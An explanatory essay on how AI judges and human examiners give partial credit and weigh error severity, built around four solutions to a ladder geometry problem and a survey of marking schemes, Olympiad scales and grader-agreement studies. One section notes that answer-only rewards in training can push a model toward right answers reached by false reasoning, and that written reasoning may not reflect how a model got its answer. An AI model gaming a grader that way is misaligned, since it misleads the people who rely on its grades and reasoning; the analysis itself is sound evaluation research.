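# Grading partial credit and error severity when an AI judges multi-step work

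## Four solutions to one problem, and what a grade has to tell apart

An AI judge is a language model that takes a problem and a solution and returns a grade, usually with reasons. Universities are trying out AI judges on exam scripts, and AI developers use them to compare models and train new ones. Much of the work they grade has several steps, which raises the old problem of partial credit. The grader has to decide how many marks to take off for a trivial mistake or a serious one, and how to grade a right answer reached by bad reasoning. These questions all come up even in a school geometry problem.

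A 10 m ladder leans against a wall with its foot 6 m from the wall. A cable runs from the top of the ladder to a point on the ground 15 m from the wall. How long is the cable?

Four solvers, who could be pupils or AI models, hand in the following.

- A) The ladder is the longest side of a right triangle, so its top is at a height of √(100 − 36) = √64 = 8 m. The cable is the longest side of a second right triangle, with shorter sides 8 and 15, so it measures √(64 + 225) = √289 = 17 m.
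- B) The method is the same, but the solver writes 100 − 36 = 54. The height becomes √54, about 7.35 m, and the cable √(54 + 225) = √279, about 16.70 m.
- C) The solver writes that the squares of the two known sides always add up to the square of the third, and so adds where A subtracts. The height becomes √(100 + 36) = √136, about 11.66 m, and the cable √(136 + 225) = √361 = 19 m.
- D) The solver writes that the sides of a right triangle rise in equal steps, so the side between 6 and 10 must be 8. From there D does what A does and gets 17 m.

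A judge that checks only the final answer passes A and D and fails B and C, but neither pair deserves the same grade. B understood the problem, identifying the two triangles and the longest side in each, but made a subtraction error. D did not know how to find the height and got it right only because 6, 8 and 10 happen to rise in equal steps. The only right triangles whose sides do that are the 3-4-5 triangle and its scaled copies. The rule fails on D's own second triangle, which has sides 8, 15 and 17. For a 13 m ladder with its foot 5 m out, the rule gives a height of 9 m instead of the correct 12 m.

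Marking by distance from the right answer does not help much. B misses by 30 cm and C by 2 m, so distance happens to put them in the right order here. But if B had subtracted correctly and then added 64 and 225 to get 389, the cable would have come out at 19.72 m. That is further off than C's answer, though the mistake would have been as trivial as the one B actually made.

### Names for what went wrong

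B's mistake is a slip, a local mistake in carrying out a correct method, such as an arithmetic or copying error. C and D each contain a conceptual error, meaning a wrong method, a false principle or an invalid inference that would mislead the solver on other problems too. That effect on other problems is the main difference between the two kinds of error, since B's 54 is almost no help in predicting how B will do on the next problem. Brown and Burton argued in 1978, as *MalruleLib* (2026) recounts, that many errors come from following a coherent but incorrect procedure. A child who thinks 0.29 is larger than 0.3 because 29 is larger than 3 will get many other decimal comparisons wrong in a predictable way.

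C's error counts as conceptual because of the sentence C wrote. If C had written only the plus sign, nobody could tell whether C held a false belief or simply wrote a plus for a minus. Graders often face this ambiguity. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) classifies pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions with a codebook that defines a procedural slip as "correct strategy, wrong execution" and a conceptual gap as reasoning that reveals a wrong underlying idea. The codebook also has a separate class for choosing the wrong operation, which would probably include a bare plus sign. Even with these definitions, two researchers who knew the codebook well disagreed on 29 of 100 cases before discussing them.

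A gap is a missing or unjustified step that the argument needs. (The tutoring codebook uses "conceptual gap" to mean a conceptual error.) All four solutions, including A, have a gap, because the cable comes to 17 m only if its lower end lies straight out from the wall below the ladder's top, and none of them includes this condition. Most markers would probably let that pass. A solution that gave only "the height is 8 m", without any working, would have a larger gap. Removing D's sentence about equal steps would leave exactly that solution. So a judge that penalizes a false reason more than a missing one gives the solver a motive to leave the reasons out.

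D as a whole is an unsound correct answer, meaning that the final answer is right but the written reasoning does not establish it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such solutions false positives in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. In one of their examples, a solver cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. The error need not be conceptual. In another example, the solver computes *x* as −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of *x*.

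Real pupils also produce solutions like D. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a pupil's answer of −3 to (−8) − (−5), based on the reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and the problem contains negatives. The answer is right, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). The paper cites a principle of test design that a pupil should not be able to answer a question correctly while still holding a key misconception. The ladder problem is partly to blame for D because its convenient 6 and 10 break this principle.

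B and C both get the height wrong but use it correctly in later steps. If the height were √54, the length of the cable would be √(54 + 225). Follow-through is credit for later steps that are correct given an earlier wrong value. D doesn't need it because D's height is correct.

Severity is how much an error should count against the work, and it means little until someone states the criterion. The errors in C and D are worse than B's if the criterion is what they show about the solver's understanding, but D's doesn't matter if the criterion is the effect on the answer. If a rigger cuts a cable to each solver's figure, B's slip is the worst error, because B's cable is 30 cm short and useless, while C's is 2 m too long and can be trimmed.

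### Grading the answer and grading the steps

An AI judge always gets the problem and the solution to grade. It may also get a reference solution, which is known to be correct, and a marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points on that problem. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a judge for competition proofs that takes all four and returns a whole number from 0 to 7. How a judge uses this material depends a good deal on its instructions, and developers write very different ones.

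At one end, *V1* (2026), a paper on models that check their own solutions, uses a prompt that tells the judge to base its rating solely on the final answer. The judge may use the reasoning to decide whether the answer is trustworthy, but may not give credit for the quality of the method. A judge that followed this prompt exactly would rate D as highly as A.

At the other end, the judge in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) checks a proof step by step and accepts it only if every step is rigorously justified. D fails, as it should, but B also fails, in the same way as C. The prompt sorts problems into "critical errors", which include both logical fallacies and miscalculations (one of its examples is 2 + 3 = 6), and "justification gaps". After a critical error, the judge must not check any later step that relies on it,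 so it never checks B's correct second half. This is the opposite of follow-through. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues. This suits Huang and Yang's purpose of finding the flaws in an Olympiad proof so that a model could repair them, but for grading the four solvers it is nearly as coarse as checking the answer.

| Solution | Height | Cable | Answer right? | Every step right? | Kind of error |
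|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 m | 17 m | yes | yes | none |
| B | 7.35 m | 16.70 m | no | no | slip |
| C | 11.66 m | 19 m | no | no | conceptual |
| D | 8 m | 17 m | yes | no | conceptual |

A judge that reports checks on both the answer and the steps still cannot distinguish B from C unless it also reports what kind of error it found.

A middle course is to compare the intermediate values with known correct ones, as *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) does for engineering problems. A program can do most of the checking, and the comparison shows how far a solution got before it went wrong. On the ladder problem, it would catch B and C at the height. It would miss D, whose height is 8 m like A's, because D's error can only be found by reading the reasons. Gull and colleagues tested for this weakness by planting 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. Their automatic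 checks flagged none of them, and four AI judges labelled at most about a third as errors.

AI models write many solutions like B and D. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by three AI models to hard physics questions. They found 130 with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and a false step, so roughly one right answer in six had an error behind it. They did not count a step as false merely because its justification was incomplete, so these error counts leave out any such gaps. As for solutions like B, experts read 137 wrong answers for Gull and colleagues and attributed most of them to calculation slips.

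### Three uses of a grade

How much these confusions matter depends on what the grade is for.

One use of a grade is reporting how good the work is to a student, a teacher or the developer of a model. This use requires the points themselves to be right. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared marks from six AI configurations with those of human graders on a university exam in discrete mathematics. The first, strict instructions made the AI judges too harsh on valid partial reasoning. More generous instructions brought one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, much closer to the human totals, reducing its average error from 12.66 points to 8.00. Yet its marks tracked the differences between students less well, with their correlation with the human totals falling from 0.58 to 0.34. These correlations are shaky because there were only 28 scripts,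 but they illustrate that more accurate points don't guarantee a more accurate ranking of students.

When a judge's grades are used to choose the best of several solutions, only the order they put the solutions in matters, mainly at the top. Ma and colleagues had their judge pick one proof out of 16 for each problem. Its picks averaged 4.14 points out of 7 by the experts' marks. The picks of a judge that could only say right or wrong averaged 2.48, and always picking the proof the experts marked highest would have averaged 4.62. A right-or-wrong judge can't choose among the proofs it passes or among those it fails, and on hard problems most proofs fail. If a model has produced B, C and D but no A, B is the solution most worth keeping and repairing, but a judge of final answers will pick D.

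The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts with high grades more likely in future. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used grades from an AI judge to train a model to write proofs. The judge gave each proof one of three grades: complete and rigorous, sound overall with minor errors or omitted details, or fatally flawed. They also used the judge's grades to choose the most promising proofs for further work.

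It need not be equally good for all of them. *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on a small model that writes proofs, compared possible judges by how far each grade lay above or below the average for all attempts at the same problem, because a constant difference between judges does not affect this kind of training. A judge that takes one point off every solution would be unfair to every student in an exam but would do no harm here. A tie between A and D would do harm. If the reward depends only on the answer, training pushes the model towards D's false rule as hard as towards A's method, and away from B's method, which is the same as A's.

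Training also makes it important to distinguish soundness from faithfulness. A solution is sound if its written steps are valid and establish the answer, and faithful if the model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. D is unsound, but it is faithful if the model got its 8 from the equal steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, allow that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. A is sound, but it would be unfaithful if the model had remembered the answer 17 and composed the derivation afterwards. A judge that sees only the written solution has no direct access to the computation behind it, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, so it would give A the same grade whether the model derived 17 or remembered it.

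## How human examiners give partial credit, and how far they agree

Human examiners, like AI judges, can mark only what is on the page. Existing exam marking conventions cover most of the decisions needed to grade the four ladder solutions, though the conventions differ between exams.

### Method, accuracy and follow-through

School examiners in England usually divide the marks for a calculation into method marks, for choosing and attempting a valid step, and accuracy marks, for the value that step should produce. An accuracy mark normally depends on its method mark, so a correct value from a wrong method earns nothing. For example, suppose the ladder problem carries four marks: one for subtracting 36 from 100, one for the height of 8 m, one for adding the square of the height to the square of 15, and one for the cable length of 17 m.

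| Marking rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy marks independent of method, no follow-through | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy marks depend on method, no follow-through | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy marks depend on method, with follow-through | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, but marking stops at a conceptual error | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When accuracy marks are independent of method marks, D scores higher than B. Making accuracy marks depend on method removes D's mark for the lucky 8, but D still earns both marks on the second triangle. Follow-through gives B and C one more mark each. B scores well above C and D only when the marker treats a conceptual error differently from a slip.

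The University of Glasgow has a rule of that kind for its engineering exams. The James Watt School of Engineering's *Marking Exam Papers* (2021) requires markers to keep following the working after a minor error in arithmetic or copying, and to give an otherwise correct solution full marks less a small deduction. After a serious conceptual error or an incorrect principle, markers award nothing more, though the candidate may "recover" in a later part of the question. The school made these rules compulsory after external examiners criticised it for having no explicit ones.

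The chance to recover means that marks depend a good deal on how the question is laid out. If the ladder problem is a single question, C and D get nothing after their false principles. If the examiner instead asks for the height in part (a) and the cable in part (b), both can earn the marks for (b), so the same script goes from zero to half marks.

Glasgow's markers mostly start from zero and award marks for correct work listed in the scheme. Starting from full marks and deducting can give very different results, because a fixed deduction per error ignores how much of the solution the error spoils. A marker who starts from 4 and takes off one mark per error gives 3 to each of B, C and D, who made one error each. Glasgow deducts marks only for small faults such as missing units, poor arithmetic or writing "sin θ = 0.5 = 30°". Markers should also avoid penalising a candidate severely for repeating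 the same type of error, provided the repeats don't invalidate the later working.

Even a slip can end follow-through if it changes the nature of the problem. In the school's example, an error makes an underdamped resonant system, which oscillates as it settles, look overdamped, which would mean it settles without oscillating. The later working is then too different to earn marks. The marker doesn't have to work out a new solution from the candidate's mistake, and stops awarding marks once it is no longer clear that the working is correct.

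That limit reflects the marker's workload as much as the candidate's understanding, and other markers are willing to do more work. In *How Are Proofs Graded?*, a logic instructor describes deleting a student's wrong or unnecessary steps and completing the proof in as few steps as possible. The points depend on the proportions of the repaired proof. A necessary step with a wrong justification earns at least half credit, with the exact amount depending on how much repair the justification needed.

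According to *How can we emulate human marking of students' working*, a page from a research agenda on computer-based maths assessment, a computer algebra system can also recalculate a later answer as though the earlier wrong value were right. But such systems often receive only the final answers, so test designers break a question into steps to get intermediate answers they can mark. This tells the student which method to use and can remove the challenge of the original question. An AI judge that reads the whole solution avoids this problem.

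### What a bare answer is worth

Examiners differ widely on correct answers without working. *Interpreting the Maths mark scheme* (2025) is guidance for teachers who mark a set of online school tests. On the tests' two-mark "Show Your Working" questions, a correct answer can earn both marks with no working. A correct and complete method earns one mark even if it contains several arithmetic errors or never reaches a final answer. Under these rules, B would get one mark and D would presumably get two.

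In mathematical Olympiads, where school pupils write full proofs, an answer without a proof usually earns no points. Evan Chen, who runs the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), includes several past marking schemes in *Guidance for problem captains* (2025), which advises the contest's scheme writers. One scheme gives 0 points for only stating the correct answer to an algebra problem, but deducts one point if an otherwise complete solution ends with an incorrect answer.

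Glasgow's engineering school gives no marks for irrelevant material, even when it is correct, because candidates might otherwise memorise answers to past questions and write those out. It also gives no marks for "effort", though it says students widely believe that it does.

### The Olympiad and Putnam scales

Olympiad graders traditionally mark each problem out of 7, but they don't use the seven points evenly. Writing under a pseudonym, Chen set out the traditional scale in vEnhance (2024), in *Against exploitable rubrics*:

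- 7 for a solved problem
- 6 for a tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired
- 5 for a small gap or mistake away from the centre of the argument
- 2 for a lot of genuine progress
- 1 for progress that is significant and not trivial
- 0 for special cases and "busy work".

Scores of 3 and 4 are rare. The grader first decides whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem, then adjusts by a point or two. B would probably get a 6 on this scale, and D, who lacks the idea needed for the first triangle, at most a 2.

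The points for the parts of a solution therefore need not add up to the points for the whole. Chen describes two-part problems on which either half earns 2 points and both halves together earn 7, which graders write as "2 + 2 = 7". A contestant who makes several small opening observations may get credit only for the best of them. Deductions need not match awards either. A nearly complete solution might lose one point for omitting the easy first case of a proof by induction, but a contestant who proves only that case won't necessarily earn a point for it.

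Chen wants a contestant's total to be roughly seven times the number of problems solved. If incomplete attempts earned generous credit, a contestant who solved nothing could outscore one who solved a problem. Chen acknowledges the main counterargument, that low scores discourage students. American contests are among the strictest with partial credit, while the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is more generous. Chen's earlier post objects that IMO schemes increasingly add up points for separate parts of a solution. Contestants who know this have a reason to hunt for easy points, for instance by working through special cases with no intention of solving the problem.

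Scheme writers also can't anticipate every solution. Chen tells them not to try, and to have one person, the "problem captain", decide all the odd cases so that they are at least treated consistently. *Contest Rules FAQs*, on Chen's website, explains that at the IMO each country's team leaders argue for their own students' scores with coordinators. The coordinators see every country's papers on one problem and try to keep the marking uniform.

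The Putnam Competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has twelve questions worth 10 points each. It is so hard that the median total was 0 out of 120 in five of the years from 1967 to 2012 and 1 in another eight, by Gallian's count in *The Putnam Competition from 1938-2012*. Its graders settle more of the marking scheme as they mark. In *48 Hours of Putnam*, a diary of two days' grading, Beezer (2004) describes sampling a few papers with a partner, agreeing on what a 10 would require, and putting off most decisions about partial credit until particular cases came up.

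About an hour later, Beezer and the partner disagreed about a proof that was basically complete but had one wrong detail. The paper deserved an 8 or a 9 if the detail was minor, but a 2 if it was really equivalent to a key step. Beezer thought it was a 2 and the partner thought it was an 8. They argued until Beezer gave way, and they noted the decision for later papers. Beezer calls these the toughest decisions graders make. Both graders had found and understood the error, yet they were six points apart on a ten-point scale. Such differences are larger when graders mainly use the ends of the scale, because they rarely give middle scores such as a 5.

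### Agreement on whole exams

The best-known early finding is that examiners agree poorly. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes how Starch and Elliott had 142 teachers mark copies of the same English paper out of 100 in 1912, and the marks ranged from 50 to 98. They expected closer agreement in mathematics, but when they repeated the exercise with a geometry paper in 1913, the marks varied even more. They suggested that some teachers had taken marks off for the paper's poor appearance while others had ignored it, and that teachers from different schools had different standards.

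Later studies for English examination bodies found almost the opposite. Murphy compared original marks with re-marks on the 1977 exams in O level mathematics, normally taken at 16, and A level pure mathematics, normally taken at 18. On six papers, one of them marked by computer, the correlations ranged from 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. On three A level English papers from 1976, they were only 0.73 to 0.85. According to Massey and Raikes in *Item-Level Examiner Agreement*, Newton reported in 1996 that correlations for the GCSE, which replaced the O level, were 0.992 to 0.997 in mathematics and 0.87 to 0.95 in English.

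These results conflict less than they seem to. Starch and Elliott reported the gap between the harshest and the most generous of a large group of teachers, and such a gap tends to widen as more teachers join. The later studies compared examiners working for exam boards, on highly structured questions, and reported correlations. A constant difference between examiners doesn't affect a correlation, so if one examiner gave every script ten marks fewer than another, their marks would still correlate perfectly. Correlations also tend to be higher when the candidates differ widely in ability. Examiners' marks can therefore correlate highly and still differ in ways that matter to candidates. Meadows and Billington describe a 1992 study by Taylor in which pairs of moderators re-marked coursework. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.97 in mathematics and similar in English, yet the re-marks would have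 changed the grades of about a fifth of the candidates.

Examiners can also agree closely on a whole exam while disagreeing about single questions. Massey and Raikes compared three or four sets of marks on about 300 scripts in each of five subjects, none of them mathematics. In A level chemistry, differences between candidates, rather than between examiners, accounted for 0.992 of the variation in marks on the whole paper, but as little as 0.638 on individual questions. The paper had more than forty questions, so an examiner's harsh and generous decisions largely cancelled out. An AI judge usually grades one problem at a time, so the single-question figures are the fair comparison.

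Examiners agreed most on questions that let candidates write very little. Agreement averaged 0.95 or more on fixed-answer questions in every subject that had them, and between 0.84 and 0.88 on one-mark questions that needed a few written words. On the three-mark economics questions, it averaged 0.52.

A more detailed marking scheme did not guarantee better agreement. When examiners marked sociology essays against four broad levels, their agreement averaged about 0.83. On the longer economics answers, whose scheme had far more content, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Massey and Raikes speculate that examiners can't hold such a complex scheme in mind while they read. There were so few questions of each type that the subject could equally explain the difference.

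### Mathematicians marking the same proofs

Examiners have much more to disagree about when they mark proofs. Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, asked four professors to mark six proofs that undergraduates had written in discrete mathematics or geometry courses. In a second interview, the professors reconsidered three of the proofs after reading one another's marks and comments, and marked a seventh. On five of the seven proofs, their scores differed by at least 3 points out of 10.

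The four professors agreed on what makes a good proof. They put logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding first, and gave little weight in the score to notation, layout and grammar. But they had difficulty applying these standards, and Moore describes hard judgments about how serious an error was and what thinking had led the student to it. A study of four professors and seven proofs is too small to show how large such differences usually are, but it shows that graders who share principles can still give different marks.

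Miller, Infante and Weber (2018), in *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, studied how nine mathematicians at one American university judged three proofs. The researchers wrote two versions of each proof, one complete and one with small omissions, such as failing to define a new variable. The mathematicians first saw the incomplete versions as a colleague's lecture material and said whether they were correct. They then saw the same texts as student work, along with the complete versions, and marked them out of 10. They often gave a proof full credit when they attributed it to an instructor and a different score when they attributed it to a student.

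Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) report the reasons in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, a later analysis of the same interviews. One mathematician admitted reading the colleague's proof on the assumption that it would be correct. Several thought gaps in a lecture were useful because they make students think, but they wanted students to include the details as evidence of understanding. Everyone saw the colleague's version first and may have read more critically the second time, so the order of the tasks may have exaggerated the contrast.

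The mathematicians also disagreed about what a gap in a proof shows about a student. One did not mind a student going straight from *n*² being even to *n* being even, because a student "wouldn't say it without understanding it". Another wanted "crystal-clear arguments" in an introductory course, because the course was meant to teach students to write them. A third would accept an incomplete proof from a student in a more advanced course but find it less convincing from a beginner. Three of the nine said they would be more lenient in an exam than on homework, where students have time to fill in the details.

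So these mathematicians were partly grading the student's understanding, using the proof as evidence. An AI judge can't consider the course or the occasion unless its instructions describe them. It could still try to infer understanding from a confident leap in the proof, but this is riskier when the solver is an AI model. A model may have seen the same leap in many published proofs, so making it may show only familiarity.

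Mathematicians do not always disagree this much. Davies and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Inglis and others in which mathematicians differed over whether several proofs were valid, and applied mathematicians were more willing than pure mathematicians to accept an argument. In a similar 2019 study, Weber and Czocher found substantial agreement except on unusual cases, such as proofs that relied on a computer or a diagram. In 2020, Davies also found high reliability with comparative judgement, in which graders pick the better of two texts instead of giving marks. Mathematicians may find it easier to agree on which text is better than on how many points separate the two.

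### Hiding the points from the marker

If graders disagree mainly about how many marks to deduct for an error, one remedy is to have someone else set the deduction. Moons and Vandervieren tested this in *Blind versus visible checkbox grading* with the Exam Commission of the Flemish government, which runs exams for people who can't graduate through the regular school system. The exam designers listed the likely correct steps and mistakes for each question and assigned marks to each. Assessors then ticked the items that applied to a student's answer, and the computer worked out the grade. On one drawing question, for example, a student earned 1 mark for a correctly placed point and lost half a mark for drawing a whole line instead of a segment.

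Ten assessors, three who designed the exam and seven outside teachers, marked the same 30 students on ten questions. Half saw the points only on the odd-numbered questions, and the other half saw them only on the even-numbered ones. The researchers expected hiding the points to help, because assessors often change what they ticked when they dislike the grade the scheme produces.

Hiding the points made little difference overall. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.722 with the points hidden and 0.698 with them shown, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.224). The results for individual questions went both ways:

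| Question | Points hidden | Points shown | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, complex numbers | 0.812 | 0.687 | 0.045 |
| 3, modelling with matrices | 0.520 | 0.420 | 0.007 |
| 4, matrices of linear equations | 0.723 | 0.873 | 0.004 |
| 5, equations of a plane | 0.909 | 0.760 | 0.035 |

The other six questions showed no significant difference. With ten separate tests, the results for questions 2 and 5 could well be flukes.

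On question 5, one item was a missing curly bracket around a system of equations, and ticking it deducted a third of the question's points. Assessors who could see the deduction ticked the item much less often than assessors who couldn't, although they were marking the same students. Their opinion of how many points the mistake should lose affected whether they recorded it. The same could happen to an AI judge that lists errors and assigns points in one pass, though an experiment on ten people can't establish that.

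Showing the points seems to have helped on question 4, which had a complicated scheme. Moons and Vandervieren think that assessors used the points as a check, because if two similar answers got different grades, one had probably been ticked wrongly. They conclude that hiding points suits strict schemes that leave no room for nearly correct answers, as long as the schemes are not too complex. The assessors preferred to see the points.

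### Missed errors, different weights and possible remedies

Graders can disagree because one of them misses an error or because they weigh the same error differently. Moore (2014), in *When Mathematicians Grade Proofs, Why Don't They Agree?*, lists four reasons for the spread in the professors' scores: performance errors, which would include overlooking a flaw; the professors' disposition toward grading; their judgments about the seriousness of errors and the student's understanding; and the context. The last three can produce different scores even when every grader has seen the same flaw.

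The other evidence on proofs supports the same conclusion, though it gives no exact shares. Beezer and a partner both saw the same flaw, but one scored it as a 2 and the other as an 8. The nine mathematicians could all follow the incomplete proofs but differed over whether the omissions mattered. In the Flemish study, however, agreement was still far from perfect even though the designers had fixed every weight and half of the marking was done with the weights hidden. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from missed errors, but some comes from deciding whether an answer fits a description. On question 3, for example, one item required a list of keywords, and assessors who saw the points were more willing to tick it when a few keywords were missing. Fixing the weights therefore turned some of the disagreement about severity into disagreement about what counts as an error.

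Marking schemes probably help examiners agree, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In Murphy's studies, the most reliably marked exams had highly structured questions and analytic marking. Such questions also leave less to judge, so the reliability can't all be due to the scheme. Prescriptive wording doesn't always work either. Meadows and Billington describe a 1986 study by Wolf and Silver in which workplace assessors had apparently very precise criteria but still varied enormously in what they accepted as competent. Chen advises trying out a draft scheme on randomly chosen papers, which seems sensible because it can reveal descriptions that graders read differently.

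The case for training is even weaker. A 1991 study by Alton, which Meadows and Billington also describe, looked at teachers who had taken courses in assessing GCSE coursework. In computer studies, which was marked out of 60, only 42 per cent of their marks came within 4 points of a moderator's. Without a comparison group of untrained teachers, the study can't show whether the courses helped, but a good deal of disagreement clearly remained after them.

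Using several markers has better support, though the clearest figures concern essays. In a 1951 study, Finlayson had children write two essays a week apart and asked the same markers to assess both. The marks for the two essays correlated at 0.69 for a single marker and at 0.86 for a team of six. Combining marks evens out individual quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all the markers share. It also requires each marker to judge the work afresh. Glasgow's "check marking" doesn't do this, because the second person looks for unmarked pages and wrong totals and wouldn't correct the mark for a badly misjudged error.

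The Putnam graders discuss their marking and read some papers a second time. One grader re-marks all the papers of the top individuals and teams on a problem, partly to apply partial credit consistently and partly so that papers marked early benefit from what the graders learned later in the session. This should make the marks more consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the agreed mark is right. If Beezer had been the more persuasive of the two, later papers with the same flaw might have scored 2 instead of 8.

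## Deciding how serious an error is

Beezer and the other Putnam grader both asked whether the wrong detail was a key step of the proof. Graders who ask different questions can disagree even more. They may consider an error serious because it changed the answer, because it shows a false belief that would cause mistakes on other problems, because much of the argument depends on it or it is hard to repair, or because it would harm someone who acted on the work. These criteria give different results on the ladder problem.

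| Criterion | B writes 100 − 36 = 54 | C always adds the squares | D makes the sides rise in equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer | 17 m becomes 16.70 m | 17 m becomes 19 m | none |
| False belief that would carry over | no | yes | yes |
| What depends on the faulty step | every later number | every later number | the reason for the height, but no number |
| Repair needed | redo one subtraction | learn when to subtract | find another way to get the height |
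| Harm if a rigger cuts the cable | too short to use | 2 m to trim off | none |

B's slip does the most harm, yet it is the easiest to repair and shows the least about what B understands.

Dependence and repair are different criteria, as B shows. Every number after the subtraction is wrong, so a marker who counts the lines affected by the slip will consider it serious. A marker who asks what it would take to fix the solution, as Olympiad graders traditionally do, will consider it trivial, because B's plan needs no change.

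### Scales built on the answer

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, needed a set of known errors to test a training method. They had an AI grader find the errors in models' wrong answers to logic puzzles and hard mathematics problems. The grader was given a reference solution, quoted the sentence where each error occurred, and rated the error from 1 to 5 by how much it contributed to the wrong answer. A 5 meant the error directly caused the wrong answer. B's subtraction and C's false rule would both get a 5. D would get no rating, because the grader received only solutions with wrong answers.

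B is hard to score because its error is the only cause of the wrong answer but is also a "minor slip" in the ordinary sense, which is how the prompt describes a 1. A 5 fits the scale's definition better, but a judge that relied on the labels at the two ends could defend a 1.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophic error as one that is highly likely to make the final answer wrong. A model extracted such errors from wrong solutions in coding, mathematics and chemical engineering, producing a checklist of about 250 items for each field. A judge then reads a summary of each new solution, with abandoned approaches left out, and marks the solution wrong if even one item applies.

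The word "likely" matters for D, whose equal-steps rule did no damage here but would on most other ladders. If the checklist contained that rule, D would fail. An error's effect in one solution can be a matter of luck, but its usual effect on answers comes close to measuring whether it would mislead the solver elsewhere.

### A scale built on false beliefs

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, put false beliefs at the top of their scale. In their system, several AI judges list the defects in a solution independently, and the system then combines the lists. Each defect gets one of four levels:

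- fatal, if the reasoning contains a false general rule or fact that a model trained on it would carry over to other tasks, such as a wrong formula
- major, if the error is significant but local, such as one arithmetic mistake
- minor, if it is a small imprecision that doesn't affect the outcome, such as a rounding difference
- neutral, if it is only a different approach or style.

B's slip is major, and the errors in C and D are fatal. This ranking suits one of the system's purposes, keeping bad reasoning out of training data.

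The levels use different criteria, though: false beliefs separate fatal from major, while the effect on the outcome helps to separate major from minor. The judges also consider whether later steps depend on the error. In one Olympiad solution printed in the paper, the solver claims that every root of a polynomial, apart from 1, has an absolute value below 1. In the simplest case the polynomial is (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2), so −2 is a root and the claim is false. The judge rated the claim fatal, explaining that the rest of that case depends on it. This dependence is a good reason to think the proof has failed, but weak evidence that the solver would go wrong on other problems.

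Wang and colleagues also give each later step the severity of any error it builds on. D's calculation of the cable would therefore be fatal too, although D handles the second triangle correctly. Maniparambil and colleagues tell their grader to report a later step only if it introduces a new error, so a solution with one error under their convention can have several under Wang's, before anyone has assigned points.

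Some evidence suggests that the fatal label reflects how serious an error is. On problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the judges found an average of 0.17 fatal defects in one model's solutions with right answers and 2.31 in those with wrong answers. The average for defects of all kinds rose proportionally less, from 0.99 to 4.86. But a judge that called an error fatal whenever it made the answer wrong would produce a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the severity labels were right, and their main accuracy scores treat minor, major and fatal defects alike.

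They did test whether the judges' comments helped the model correct itself. On a second attempt at problems where the judges had found defects, the model succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when it was told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2 per cent when it was also told what was wrong and how serious it was. Because the model received the explanation and the severity together, the explanation alone may account for the improvement.

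### Scales built on harm

The harm an error could do depends on which way a number is wrong and on facts that the working may not contain, such as what the number is for. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) puts a dose ten times too high at the top of its four severity levels and a dose ten times too low one level down, though a misplaced decimal point could cause either. The patient's condition also matters. Skipping a magnesium replacement reaches the top level if the patient's magnesium is below 1.0 mg/dL. These levels follow predefined rules that no clinician has reviewed.

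Written examples can make a severity scale easier to apply. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) gives its judge examples for several points on a scale from 0 to 5. Among treatment instructions, "stop your insulin" is a 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse is a 1.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, combine harm with dependence. They planted errors of 14 types in step-by-step medical reasoning. One type covers mistakes in quantities, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms and getting a dose wrong by a factor of 1,000. Each altered solution has a severity score:

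severity = 0.35 × share of steps affected + 0.35 × safety criticality of the step + 0.30 × weight of the error type

Criticality runs from 0.1 for a minor step to 1 for a critical one. A slip that affects only one step out of ten, a critical one, scores 0.035 + 0.35 = 0.385 before the weight for the error type is applied. An error that begins in a minor step and affects all ten also scores 0.35 + 0.035 = 0.385, so a slip that an exam marker would forgive can score as high as an error that invalidates the whole argument.

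The formula's reliability depends on its inputs. The 86 physicians who reviewed the planted errors did not rate how harmful they were. A separate rule sorts the solutions into four levels, but 97.3 per cent of the 6,500 test cases fall into the top two, so the levels do little to distinguish one error from another.

### Matching the criterion to the use

A teacher deciding what to teach next should look for false beliefs, since reteaching right triangles to B would waste time. Someone about to cut the cable needs to know whether the answer is right and what harm an error would cause, and knowing that B understands the method doesn't help them.

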